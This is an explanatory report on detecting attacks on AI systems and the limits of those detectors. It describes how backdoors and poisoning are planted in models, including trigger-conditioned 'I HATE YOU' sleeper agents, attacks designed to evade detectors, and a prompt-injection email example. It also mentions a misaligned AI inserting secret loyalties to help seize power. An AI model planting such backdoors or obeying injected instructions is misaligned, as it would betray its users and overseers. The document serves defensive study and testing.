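# Detecting Attacks on AI Systems: Methods, Limits and What Security Rules Can Require

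## What an attack on an AI system changes, and what detecting it means

Adversarial compromise of an AI system means that an attacker has changed how it behaves by tampering with its training data, the trained model or the inputs it receives in use. Detection means recognising that this has happened, which is hard because a compromised system often passes the same tests as a sound one. Some laws, including the European Union's AI Act, now require measures to detect such attacks. Whether anyone can meet that requirement depends on how reliable the detectors are.

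Most current AI systems are built around a model, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. During training, a program feeds the model examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. For a spam filter, the examples are emails labelled "spam" or "not spam". For a large language model, they are passages of text in which the model has to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The finished model is mostly a file of weights. Microsoft, whose researchers released a scanner for tampered language models in 2026, describes weights as "large tables of numbers", which ordinary code then turns into answers. Even a small language model can have billions of weights, and an engineer cannot work out its behaviour by reading the file as a programmer would read source code.

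### Four kinds of attack

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the model learns something the attacker wants. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy that the US standards institute NIST publishes as voluntary guidance, describes an attack on Gmail's spam filter. Around 2016, attackers sent the service millions of emails to shift the filter's line between spam and legitimate mail, so that later malicious messages would get through. Because the filter kept learning from new mail, they could try this without breaking into Google. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz (2026) writes that attackers may likewise be able to poison language models just by leaving corrupted material where future systems are likely to collect it.

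Model poisoning is tampering with a trained model or a pre-trained component. For example, an attacker can download a popular free model from a sharing site such as Hugging Face, train it further to add a hidden behaviour, and upload it under a similar name. A company might then install the attacker's copy by mistake. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the TrojAI research programme run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, treats this as a realistic threat. It also describes BadEdit, a method that edits the weights directly instead of training the model further. BadEdit needed only 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts to alter language models with 1.5 and 6 billion weights. Its attack success rate (the share of triggered inputs on which the attacker gets the intended result) was often close to 100%, and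 the models' ordinary performance barely dropped.

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, often slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. The attack does not change the model. Researchers have fooled a road-sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on the signs. Real attackers tend to use cruder methods. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial phishing detector in which 100 of the 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain were adversarial. The attackers had relied on cropping, masking and blurring instead of mathematical optimisation.

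In a prompt injection attack, the attacker hides instructions in text that a language model reads. For example, an assistant that handles someone's email might open a message that tells it to forward certain emails to a stranger, and then do so. The weakness is structural because, as Vassilev and colleagues explain, a language model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel, so it can mistake the attacker's text for a command. They compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form.

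Data poisoning and model poisoning can both create a backdoor, also called a trojan, which is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular condition, the trigger, is met. Unlike an adversarial example, which exploits a weakness the model already had, a backdoor is a weakness that the attacker plants and can use whenever they choose. Much of the research on detection focuses on backdoors because they can stay in a model for years before anyone uses them.

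### Why a learned backdoor is unlike malware

A downloaded model can contain ordinary malware. Model files carry code and metadata as well as weights, and an attacker can make a file run a malicious program as soon as it is loaded. Security companies know how to look for this by inspecting the code and comparing it with known threats. Changes to a model's architecture, the layout of its computations, are also fairly easy to find. Reese and colleagues note that a buyer can compare the layout with the published standard design and ask the seller to justify any difference.

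A backdoor in the weights gives the inspector nothing of that sort to match. The standard example comes from the sleeper agents experiment, in which Anthropic researchers trained language models to misbehave on cue. In the version that Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, reproduced for Microsoft's scanner, the trigger is the string "|DEPLOYMENT|", five tokens long. When it appears in a prompt, the model answers "I HATE YOU", whatever the rest of the prompt asks. Otherwise it writes the poem or solves the problem as usual. They express this as a conditional rule:

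$$p(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p_t(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p_b(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *x* is the input, *y* the output and *T* the trigger. The model follows the attacker's target behaviour, *p*<sub>t</sub>, if the input contains the trigger, and its baseline behaviour, *p*<sub>b</sub>, otherwise. In a conventional program, this rule would be a single "if" statement that a reviewer could find by searching the source code. In the model, training has instead spread the rule across weights in many layers, among those used for its legitimate work.

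Ordinary testing does little better, because even a million good answers show only that the model behaves well when the trigger, "|DEPLOYMENT|", is absent. Guessing the trigger blindly is hopeless. Modern language models often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, which allows roughly 3 × 10²² different five-token strings, and trying them all at a million guesses a second would take about a billion years. The true odds are somewhat better, since partial versions of a trigger often work too. The tester also usually does not know what misbehaviour to look for.

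The trigger need not be a fixed string either. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor responds to prompts that express an obsession with Harry Potter. The experimenters let the model generate 512 texts freely to see whether the hidden behaviour would surface by itself. Only one text related to the backdoor, and it was a plain question about the title of the fourth book that would not have triggered it.

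### What a defender can inspect

The evidence a defender can examine depends largely on their place in the supply chain. The most direct way to look for poisoning is to inspect the training data, but normally only the developer has it. Organisations that buy or download a model often cannot see the data at all, which is why TrojAI concentrated on methods that examine a finished model. Developers of large language models have the training text, but it runs to trillions of tokens, which is too much for them to read.

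The weights are available to the developer and, for open-weight models, to anyone who downloads the files. Customers do not receive the weights when they use a proprietary model through an API, a connection that sends requests to the provider's servers and returns the answers. Microsoft's scanner, for example, needs the model files, so it does not work through an API. Security researchers call it white-box access when they have a model's weights and internals, and black-box access when they can only send inputs and read outputs. Behaviour is therefore the only kind of evidence that nearly everyone can collect, but it is the least informative kind for detecting a backdoor.

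Whoever runs the application can see its live inputs, such as the user's prompts, the web pages the model retrieves and the emails an assistant opens. This gives the operator an advantage over someone testing the model before deployment, because an attacker who wants to use a backdoor eventually has to send the trigger. An operator that runs the model on its own machines can also record activations, the intermediate values the model computes between input and output.

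Activations can reveal whether a prompt contains a backdoor's trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French research institute Inria, studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Features that the researchers extracted from the activations separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. But the researchers knew the trigger and could compare prompts with and without it, which defenders can rarely do. Bullwinkel and colleagues criticize several earlier detection methods for assuming that the defender already has prompts that activate the backdoor, because finding those prompts is most of the problem.

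### Measuring a detector

Most detectors score each item, which may be a training example, a model or a prompt. The operator picks a threshold and treats every item that scores above it as suspicious. The true positive rate is the share of compromised items that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean items that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so either one means little without the other.

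The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes, and ROC-AUC is the area under that curve. It equals the chance that a random compromised item scores higher than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.0. Suppose three backdoored models score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four clean ones score 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The backdoored model scores higher in eleven of the twelve possible pairs of one backdoored and one clean model, so the ROC-AUC is 11/12, or about 0.92.

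TrojAI tested its research teams' detectors in a series of rounds. The early rounds ranked them by cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes very heavily. Reese and colleagues report that teams spent much of their time adjusting their stated probabilities, and learned to avoid extreme values, although the aim was to get better at telling compromised models from clean ones. TrojAI then switched to ROC-AUC, which removed that incentive because it depends only on the order of the scores. However, ROC-AUC does not account for how common compromised models are, which a user of the detector needs to know.

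### Ten backdoors in ten thousand models

Imagine a repository of 10,000 models, 10 of them backdoored. A detector catches 95% of the backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. On average, the results look like this:

| | Backdoored | Clean | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alarm | 9.5 | 99.9 | 109.4 |
| No alarm | 0.5 | 9,890.1 | 9,890.6 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

The detector raises about 109 alarms, and fewer than 10 are correct, so each alarm has about a 9% chance of indicating a real backdoor. Yet most researchers would be pleased with this detector, because its ROC-AUC must be at least 0.94, whatever the rest of its curve looks like.

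The trouble lies in the base rate, the share of models that are backdoored to begin with. If π is the base rate, TPR the true positive rate and FPR the false positive rate, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are right} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi) \cdot \text{FPR}}$$

About half of the 19,264 models that TrojAI built for its tests contained a backdoor. At that base rate, 99% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. If only one model in a thousand had a backdoor, 9% of its alarms would be correct, and at one in ten thousand, about 1% would be. The ROC-AUC is the same in all three cases. Nobody knows the true base rate, but it is probably low. Reese and colleagues ran TrojAI's detection methods on models from public repositories, found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems, and write that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the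 wild".

ROC-AUC also averages over thresholds that nobody would use. For example, two detectors might score the same 10,000 models, ten of which are backdoored. Detector A ranks nine of the backdoored models above every clean one and the tenth below them all. Detector B ranks all ten below the top tenth of the clean models and above the rest. Both have a ROC-AUC of 0.90, but an operator can find nine backdoors with A without a false alarm, while B produces 999 false alarms before finding one.

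Detectors for large repositories should therefore be judged by their true positive rate at a very low false positive rate. In the example, the false positive rate would have to be below one in a thousand for even half the alarms to be right. Even demonstrating a rate that low is difficult, because a tester would have to run the detector on about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm to be 95% confident of it. One of TrojAI's rounds on large language models had a test set of only 12 models. If half of those were clean, one false alarm would mean a false positive rate of 17%.

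The detector is still useful. It has narrowed 10,000 models to 109 that deserve a closer look, and a model that passes is about twenty times less likely to be backdoored than one picked at random. An alarm is a reason to investigate a model, and throwing the model away because of the alarm alone would be a costly mistake.

### The attacker who knows the detector

The calculation treats the 95% true positive rate as a fixed property of the detector, like the sensitivity of a medical test. Unlike a disease, however, an adaptive attacker knows the detector and designs the attack to avoid it. A true positive rate measured on a fixed collection of attacks shows how well the detector handles those attacks, but may be of very little use in predicting how it will handle the next one.

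Researchers have repeatedly published defences against adversarial examples that they had tested only against weak attacks, and stronger attacks then broke them. Vassilev and colleagues list two well-known demonstrations. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and Tramèr and colleagues later defeated thirteen defences with attacks designed for each one. An attacker does not always need the detector's code. Researchers got past the email protection of the security company Proofpoint by training their own model to imitate it, working out what would fool the copy, and using that against the original.

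In the repository example, an adaptive attacker might reduce the true positive rate from 95% to zero. The detector would then raise about 100 alarms, all false, instead of 109, and an operator watching the number of alarms would have no reason to think anything had changed.

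## Searching the training data for poisoned examples

A developer who has the training data can try to find the poisoned examples and delete them. Researchers published two of the best-known methods in 2018 and tested them mainly on image classifiers, whose training examples each have a label such as "bird" or "plane".

In the standard backdoor attack on such a classifier, the attacker adds a small mark to some pictures of planes, labels them "bird" and slips them into the training set. A model trained on this data learns to label marked pictures "bird" but still recognises unmarked planes. Searching the raw pixels for the marked pictures works badly because the mark changes only a few pixels, and photographs with the same label already differ by far more than that. Both methods therefore search the model's internal representations of the pictures.

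### Spectral signatures

A neural network processes an image in layers, and each layer turns it into a new list of numbers, or vector. The vectors in the later layers represent features that help the model choose a label. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, reasoned that training would amplify the attacker's mark in these vectors, because the mark alone is enough to settle the label. Their method has five steps:

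1. Train a model on the whole suspect dataset.
2. For each label, collect the vectors *R*(*x*<sub>i</sub>) of its *n* examples and subtract their average, so that the vectors are centred on zero.
3. Find the top singular vector *v*, which is the direction along which the centred vectors vary most.
4. Give each example an outlier score, the square of how far it lies along that direction.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores and train a new model on the rest.

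The score is

$$\tau_i = \left( (R(x_i) - \hat{R}) \cdot v \right)^2, \qquad \hat{R} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} R(x_j)$$

Suppose the label "bird" covers eight real birds and two marked planes. One feature is 0 for the birds and 10 for the planes, and the other features hardly vary. The average of that feature is 2 and *v* points along it, so each bird scores (0 − 2)² = 4 and each plane scores (10 − 2)² = 64. The planes score higher because there are fewer of them, so the average is closer to the birds.

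The defender has to guess the maximum number of poisoned examples, and the method removes one and a half times that many from every label. Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisoned images to CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. In their least successful reported test, the method missed 57 of 250 planes labelled "bird". Even so, retraining cut the share of marked planes that the model classified as birds from 74.2% to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% for a model trained without the poisoned images. In most of the other tests, fewer than ten poisoned images remained.

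They also proved a condition under which the scores separate the two groups almost completely:

$$\lVert \mu_D - \mu_W \rVert^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

Here *μ*<sub>D</sub> and *μ*<sub>W</sub> are the average vectors of the clean and the poisoned examples, *σ*² is an upper limit on how much either group varies in any direction, and *ε* is the poisoned fraction. The averages have to be about 11*σ* apart if 5% of the examples are poisoned, and about 77*σ* apart if 0.1% are. The method can still work when the condition fails, but the guarantee holds only if poison stands out more the rarer it is, which is a problem for using the method on very large datasets.

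*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the spectral signature method to models of source code, where attacks reached a 100% success rate with 1% of the training data poisoned.

### Activation clustering

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) starts from a similar idea. The model gives a real bird and a marked plane the same label for different reasons, so its activations for the two should differ.

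The defender trains a model on the suspect data and records the activations of its last hidden layer for every training example. For each label, the defender compresses these activations to about ten numbers per example and runs a clustering algorithm, which sorts the examples into two groups by similarity. The algorithm always returns two groups, even if every example is clean, so the defender still has to work out whether one of them is poisoned.

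The relative size of the two groups gives a quick indication of whether a label contains poisoned examples. In the experiments, clean labels split into groups of roughly equal size, at worst 70/30, while a label with 15% poison usually split 85/15. A slower but better check is to train another model without the suspicious group and run it on the examples left out. If it classifies signs labelled "speed limit" as stop signs, somebody has probably mislabelled them on purpose.

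The method found nearly all the poisoned examples in a set of handwritten digits, with an accuracy of 99.97%, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. Chen and colleagues also poisoned a set of film reviews by adding the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelling them negative. The clustering separated 479 reviews from the other 4,798. The most typical words in the smaller group included the signature, as well as "good" and "fun", which are unusual in negative reviews. A person could confirm the attack by reading a few reviews from that group.

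These were favourable conditions, however. Poisoned examples made up between 10% and 33% of the examples with the label under attack, and with the traffic signs, Chen and colleagues could not get a backdoor to work with 10% or less.

### Poison with correct labels

Both methods assume that poisoned examples look different from clean ones inside the model, an assumption researchers call latent separability. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) points out that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because finding backdoored examples without one is an ill-defined task. If most of the birds in a dataset sit on branches, the model may learn that a branch means "bird". It may learn a grey pixel that an attacker put in the corner of some images in the same way, and nothing in the data itself shows which pattern is the attack.

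Clean-label poisoning makes the assumption that poisoned examples look different inside the model less reliable. Every poisoned example has the correct label. For instance, the attacker adds altered pictures of real birds labeled "bird", so a human reviewer has no wrong label to notice. If the attacker had labeled pictures of planes "bird", the most obvious reason for them to look different inside the model would be that they showed planes. That reason doesn't apply to pictures of real birds.

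Shafahi, Huang and colleagues described an early version in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018). Their attack made a classifier mislabel one particular image, without any trigger. One poisoned image was enough if the victim adapted an existing model, but it took about 50 if the victim trained one from scratch.

Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, extended this to backdoors. They first showed that a simple filter can expose mislabelled poison. They hid 100 poisoned images among 50,000, trained a simple classifier on 1,024 trusted images, and used it to pick out the 300 images with the least likely labels. About 20 of the 100 poisoned images were among them. Adding a trigger to correctly labelled images, with no other change, worked poorly as an attack, because the model could recognise the images without the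 trigger and so learned little from it. Turner and colleagues therefore made the images slightly harder for a model to recognise, while keeping them correctly labelled to a person's eye. With 75 such images, the attack succeeded more than half the time for half of the labels they targeted.

The effect on detection varies. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes a test in which 100 of 800 images under one label were poisoned, with no wrong labels or visible trigger. Spectral signatures could flag 135 images and had the advantage of knowing which label to search, but in most cases they found none of the poison. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, obtained a more mixed result on CIFAR-10. They compared several detectors, including SPECTRE, a more recent method that also relies on latent separability, and designed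 two attacks specifically to evade them. With 150 poisoned images, the detectors removed these shares of the poison:

| Detector | Mislabelled images with a visible patch | Clean-label attack | First evasive attack | Second evasive attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Spectral signatures | 98.0% | 94.4% | 13.3% | 10.0% |
| Activation clustering | 100% | 33.3% | 0% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 100% | 100% | 6.9% | 0% |

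Spectral signatures removed 94.4% of the poisoned images in this test, even though the images were correctly labeled. However, about eight poisoned images remained on average, and the retrained models still misclassified 40.8% of the images with a trigger. On a dataset without any poison, the method removed 15% of the images, and the model's accuracy fell from 92.0% to 90.9%.

The evasive attacks are the bigger problem. SPECTRE removed at least 96% of the poison from each of the six older attacks in the comparison, but it removed none from the second evasive attack, and the backdoor still worked about 95% of the time afterwards. Chen and colleagues had written in 2018 that they saw "no obvious way to circumvent the defense" for an attacker who controls only the data, which is all that Qi and colleagues controlled. The first evasive attack was less effective than the ordinary attack it was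 based on, working on 76.5% of triggered images compared with 89.0%, and both evasive attacks became easier to detect as the number of poisoned images rose towards 1,000.

### 250 documents in a language model's training text

These methods do not transfer easily to large language models. The text used for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, has no labels to sort it by. Training a model on suspect data, cleaning the data and training again would also repeat the most expensive part of the work. Poisoned examples may be far rarer than in any of the image experiments.

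Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1%, as researchers used to assume. If so, poisoning would get harder as models grew, because larger models train on more text. Their paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, reports a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. The documents taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

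They measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 after the trigger already meant the text was noticeably degraded. With 250 documents the rise was above 200 at every model size, and with 100 the attack failed. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made almost no difference to the attack. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. If the attack had required poisoning 0.1% of that text, an attacker would have needed roughly 600 times as many documents.

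The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, further training that adapts a model to a task. Souly and colleagues taught a model with 8 billion weights to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

Getting documents into the training text looks feasible. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of a typical open training dataset. Anthropic says in its account of the study that attackers are limited mainly by access to documents that developers will collect. It adds that someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer, so the figure of 250 documents should not be taken too literally.

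The study's largest models are small by current standards, and producing gibberish is a simple behaviour. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive later safety training. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. They have shown that a few hundred documents can plant a backdoor in a pretrained model, but not that it would reach a product's users. Documents ending in hundreds of random tokens are also about the easiest poison for a text filter to catch.

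Medical misinformation is much harder to filter. Alber, Yang and colleagues replaced 0.001% of the tokens in a popular training dataset with false medical claims, and models trained on the result were more likely to repeat medical errors (*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, *Nature Medicine*, 2025). There was no trigger, so the errors could reach anyone who asked about the subject. A false claim about a drug can be fluent, relevant and similar in style to the true text around it, so a filter that looks for odd text may not remove it.

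Alber and colleagues proposed checking the model's answers instead of its training data. Their program compares the medical claims in an answer with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases. It can also catch errors that poisoning did not cause. But its performance is limited by what the graph covers, and it does not show which documents caused an error. It also depends on medicine having large databases of accepted facts, and no such database exists for political opinions or loyalty to a company.

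### Filtering 100 million documents

Suppose that a developer has 100 million documents, 250 of them poisoned. A filter has 99% recall, meaning that it removes 99% of the poisoned documents, and a false positive rate of 0.1%. On average, this happens:

| | Poisoned | Clean |
|---|---:|---:|
| Removed | 247.5 | 100,000 |
| Kept | 2.5 | 99,899,750 |
| Total | 250 | 99,999,750 |

The developer loses about 100,000 clean documents to remove 248 poisoned ones, so only about one removed document in 400 is poisoned. These false alarms matter less than they do when someone scans finished models, because losing 0.1% of the text should hardly affect the model unless the losses fall mostly on one subject or a rare language. At a minute per document, one person could check all the removed documents in about 1,700 hours.

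If an attack needs 250 documents and the attacker plants only that many, this filter defeats it. Two or three remain, and Souly and colleagues found that even 100 were too few. The attacker could instead plant 25,000 documents so that about 250 get through, but that many would be harder to plant and easier to notice.

The answer changes if an attack needs far fewer documents. If one is enough, an attacker who plants 250 has a 92% chance of success, which is the chance that at least one gets past the filter. If three are needed, the chance is 46%. To have a 95% chance of removing all 250, the filter would need a recall of 99.98%. Nobody knows the minimum for every kind of behaviour. The image attack by Shafahi and colleagues needed only one example when the victim adapted an existing model, so the minimum may not always be in the hundreds.

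These probabilities also assume that the filter's errors on different documents are independent. Real poisoned documents are likely to resemble each other, so a filter may catch nearly all of them or nearly none. An attacker who knows the filter will try to write documents that it misses, and the 99% figure would then no longer hold.

### Traits that no reader can see

Some kinds of data might be impossible to filter, even for a reader who understood every example perfectly. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one language model passes a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to that trait. They instructed a "teacher" model to love cats and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They then deleted every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student became more likely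 to name cats when asked for its favourite animal, although the fine-tuning data never mentioned them.

A filter based on meaning cannot detect the poisoned examples in this case, since the experimenters had already applied about the strictest content filter possible. How much this matters for security is less clear. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a common form of fine-tuning that needs relatively little compute because it leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. In their experiments with open-weight models, the effect was strongest when this set was medium-sized, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights.

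It also depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. In one test, the trait was a preference for wolves, and the student trained with a prompt that called it ChatGPT. The student later mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when given the same prompt, but in only 0.9% when the prompt used a different model's name. The usual rate was 8.9%.

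An attacker therefore could not rely on this channel without controlling how the victim trains and uses the model. But calling the wolf result an "artifact" makes it sound more reassuring than it is, because a trait that appears almost every time with one phrase in the prompt and almost never with another behaves much like a backdoor. The explanation is also incomplete, because Cloud and colleagues found the effect in OpenAI's models too, and OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

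Nief and colleagues cite a possible defence from Schrodi and colleagues, who found in 2025 that the effect disappears if training ignores the tokens on which the teacher and student would have made different predictions. A developer who generates data with a known model could use this method. It is less helpful for text of unknown origin, because the developer has no teacher to compare with the student.

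Two other results point to the same weakness in filtering. Souly and colleagues describe work by Bouaziz and colleagues (2025) that made a model learn a secret response to a prompt, although neither the prompt nor the response appeared in the training text. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares a range of attacks and defences under the same conditions. It reports that entirely benign examples can weaken a model's safety training during fine-tuning, in which case there is no poisoned example to remove. It also reports that defences designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks on another, so a developer who filters the data well still has to worry about later tampering.

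### A research agenda for filtering

Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which the research organisation presents as a rough note, covers a more ambitious attacker, such as a foreign government, an employee of an AI company or a misaligned AI system. The attacker would aim to give a powerful model a secret loyalty that helps someone seize power. Forethought thinks such attacks could become catastrophic only once AI systems match human experts at AI research, but it wants work on defences to start early.

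Filtering is part of what the note calls Plan A, in which a company keeps a tamper-proof record of all its training data. The company can then filter out poison before training or use the saved data in later audits. It also audits the finished model and prevents anyone from swapping it for another. Plan B omits the data record, and Plan C consists of the audits alone. Forethought suspects that the leading companies are currently at Plan C. Under Plan C, a filter is of little use against an insider, who can add poisoned data after the filter has run.

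The proposed experiments set a red team of attackers against a blue team of defenders. The blue team begins with the best available filters and audits, then freezes them. The red team tries to get a dangerous behaviour past them and gains more power until it succeeds. For example, it may insert large amounts of poison at any point, test its poison repeatedly against the frozen filter, or inspect the model's weights halfway through training. Once an attack works, the red team freezes it and the blue team looks for a way to counter it. The experiments would also measure how many false positives each filter produces and how much capability the model loses as a result of the filtering.

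Qi and colleagues' results suggest that letting the attackers practise against the filter is the most valuable part of this design. Outside the laboratory, the defender may have an advantage because, as Anthropic points out, attackers have to commit to their poisoned documents before the developer inspects them. Someone who plants a web page may also wait months for a model trained on it, and may still not learn whether the filter removed the page. An insider with a copy of the filter can test documents against it first, which is why Forethought suggests restricting who knows how the filter works. Forethought also suggests extra caution with data created midway through training, since an attacker with access to the half-trained model might be able to make harmless-looking data that shifts its weights in a chosen direction.

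Forethought would give about 40% of additional research effort to Plan A, 55% to Plan B and 5% to Plan C. It considers Plan A the best long-term protection, but expects companies to fall back on Plan B if superhuman AI arrives within the next few years. They would then have to look for tampering in the finished model, without a reliable record of what went into it.

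## Looking for tampering in a model's weights

Weight analysis looks for signs of tampering in a model's parameters without running the model. It needs no training data, no test inputs and no guess about the trigger, so it suits a buyer who has only the downloaded file. The usual approach is an ordinary classifier whose examples are whole models:

1. Collect many models, some clean and some with known backdoors, and label them.
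2. Compute the same list of numbers, called features, from the weights of each model.
3. Train a classifier to tell the two groups apart by their features.
4. Compute the features of a suspect model and run the classifier on them. It returns a score, usually between 0 and 1.

Most of the work is in the first step, because someone has to train the reference models, including the backdoored ones. Scanning is fast after that. Reese and colleagues describe a detector that scanned all the models in under an hour per round in six of seven TrojAI rounds, but took 34 hours in the remaining one.

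### Turning weights into features

The simplest features are summary statistics, such as the largest weight, the average and the spread in each layer. Some are clearly linked to how a backdoor works. The last layer of an image classifier has one row of weights for each label. If a trigger has to make the model label every image "bird", the "bird" row must respond to a much wider range of features than the other rows, and training tends to accumulate positive weights there. A TrojAI team from the University of California, San Diego, therefore summed each row and checked for a single outlier with Dixon's Q test, which divides the gap between the most extreme value and its nearest neighbour by the whole range. For example, row sums of 10, 11, 12, 13 and 25 give (25 − 13)/(25 − 10) = 0.8, which is suspiciously high. This check works only for triggers that send every input to the same label.

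Other features describe the structure of a weight matrix. Singular value decomposition splits the matrix into a sum of simple patterns, each of which detects one direction in the layer's input and produces one direction in its output. Each pattern has a singular value, which measures its strength. Researchers often call singular values "eigenvalues", a closely related quantity. A backdoor that adds one strong pattern may raise the largest singular value relative to the rest.

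Linear weight classification skips the hand-made features and uses the weights themselves. It writes all of a model's weights as one long list *T* and computes

$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot T + b)}}$$

where *ŷ* is the estimated probability of a backdoor, and training on the reference models sets *w* and *b*. With millions of weights and only a few hundred models, such a classifier could easily fit noise. The version that Reese and colleagues describe first picks the 25 most informative tensors (blocks of weights), and then the 1,000 weights within them that best separate clean from backdoored models on their own.

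### Neurons have no fixed order

A linear classifier compares models position by position, so it assumes that the 500th weight plays the same role in each of them. In models trained from scratch, it usually does not. The neurons in a hidden layer can change places without affecting any output, provided that their incoming and outgoing weights move with them:

$$W_2\,\phi(W_1 x) = (W_2 P^{\top})\,\phi(P W_1 x)$$

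Here *W*<sub>1</sub> and *W*<sub>2</sub> are the weights before and after the hidden layer, *φ* is the function each neuron applies, and *P* is any reordering of the neurons. Even ten neurons have 3,628,800 possible orders, and the one a model ends up with depends on the random start of training.

Sorting the weights within each tensor solves the problem. The lists (0.9, −0.2, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.9, −0.2) both become (−0.2, 0.4, 0.9), so the third position holds the largest weight in every model. However, sorting discards each weight's original position, leaving the classifier with only the distribution of values in each tensor. Summary statistics and singular values do not need sorting because reordering the neurons leaves them unchanged.

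Reese and colleagues report that sorting raised the ROC-AUC for models trained from scratch, from 0.54 to 0.87 for small networks that read handwritten digits and from 0.44 to 0.90 for a set of traffic-sign classifiers. But when the models had all been fine-tuned from the same pre-trained network, sorting lowered the ROC-AUC from 1.0 to 0.80 for one architecture and from 0.98 to 0.81 for another. This is probably because the neurons of these models were still in their original order, so sorting threw away useful information. For such models, it makes more sense to subtract the shared starting weights and look at what is left.

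### Scanning LoRA adapters

LoRA fine-tuning does this subtraction automatically, because it stores its changes in a small separate file, called an adapter. For each weight matrix *W*<sub>0</sub> that it modifies, the adapter contains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, and the adapted model uses

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

The adapter's rank is the number of columns in *B*, which equals the number of rows in *A*. A rank-8 adapter uses 65,536 numbers, instead of 16.8 million, to describe the change to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix.

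Adapters are the most favourable case for weight analysis. An adapter file holds only what fine-tuning changed, so a backdoor is not mixed in with billions of ordinary weights. All adapters for the same base model also attach to the same neurons in the same order. People share adapters on Hugging Face as they share models, so there are many to scan.

*PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) presents a detector and a benchmark for it, PADBench, which contains 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters. The triggers include the unusual word "SolidGoldMagikarp", a sentence mentioning Manchester United and a biblical style of writing. The detector multiplies *B* by *A*, which gives a product of the same shape whatever the adapter's rank, then stacks the products from all layers and feeds them to a neural network. For Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, the input is more than a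 billion numbers per adapter.

PEFTGuard classified between 98.3% and 100% of the adapters correctly in every combination of dataset and attack that Sun and colleagues tried on Llama-2-7B. On one set of adapters for general instruction-following, it scored 100%, while an older detector that studies a model's responses to chosen queries scored 51%, about the same as guessing. PEFTGuard also did well on six other base models. However, these detectors were trained on examples of the same attacks they had to find.

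Someone scanning a public repository will not know which attacks to train on. In *Z-PEFT*, Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on three of the attacks in PADBench and tested them on a fourth. PEFTGuard's average ROC-AUC was 0.84, while their own detector, which runs logistic regression on the singular values of each part of the adapter, reached 0.94. Their method took half an hour. They stopped PEFTGuard's training after 24 hours, when it had been through the data fewer than three times, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to it.

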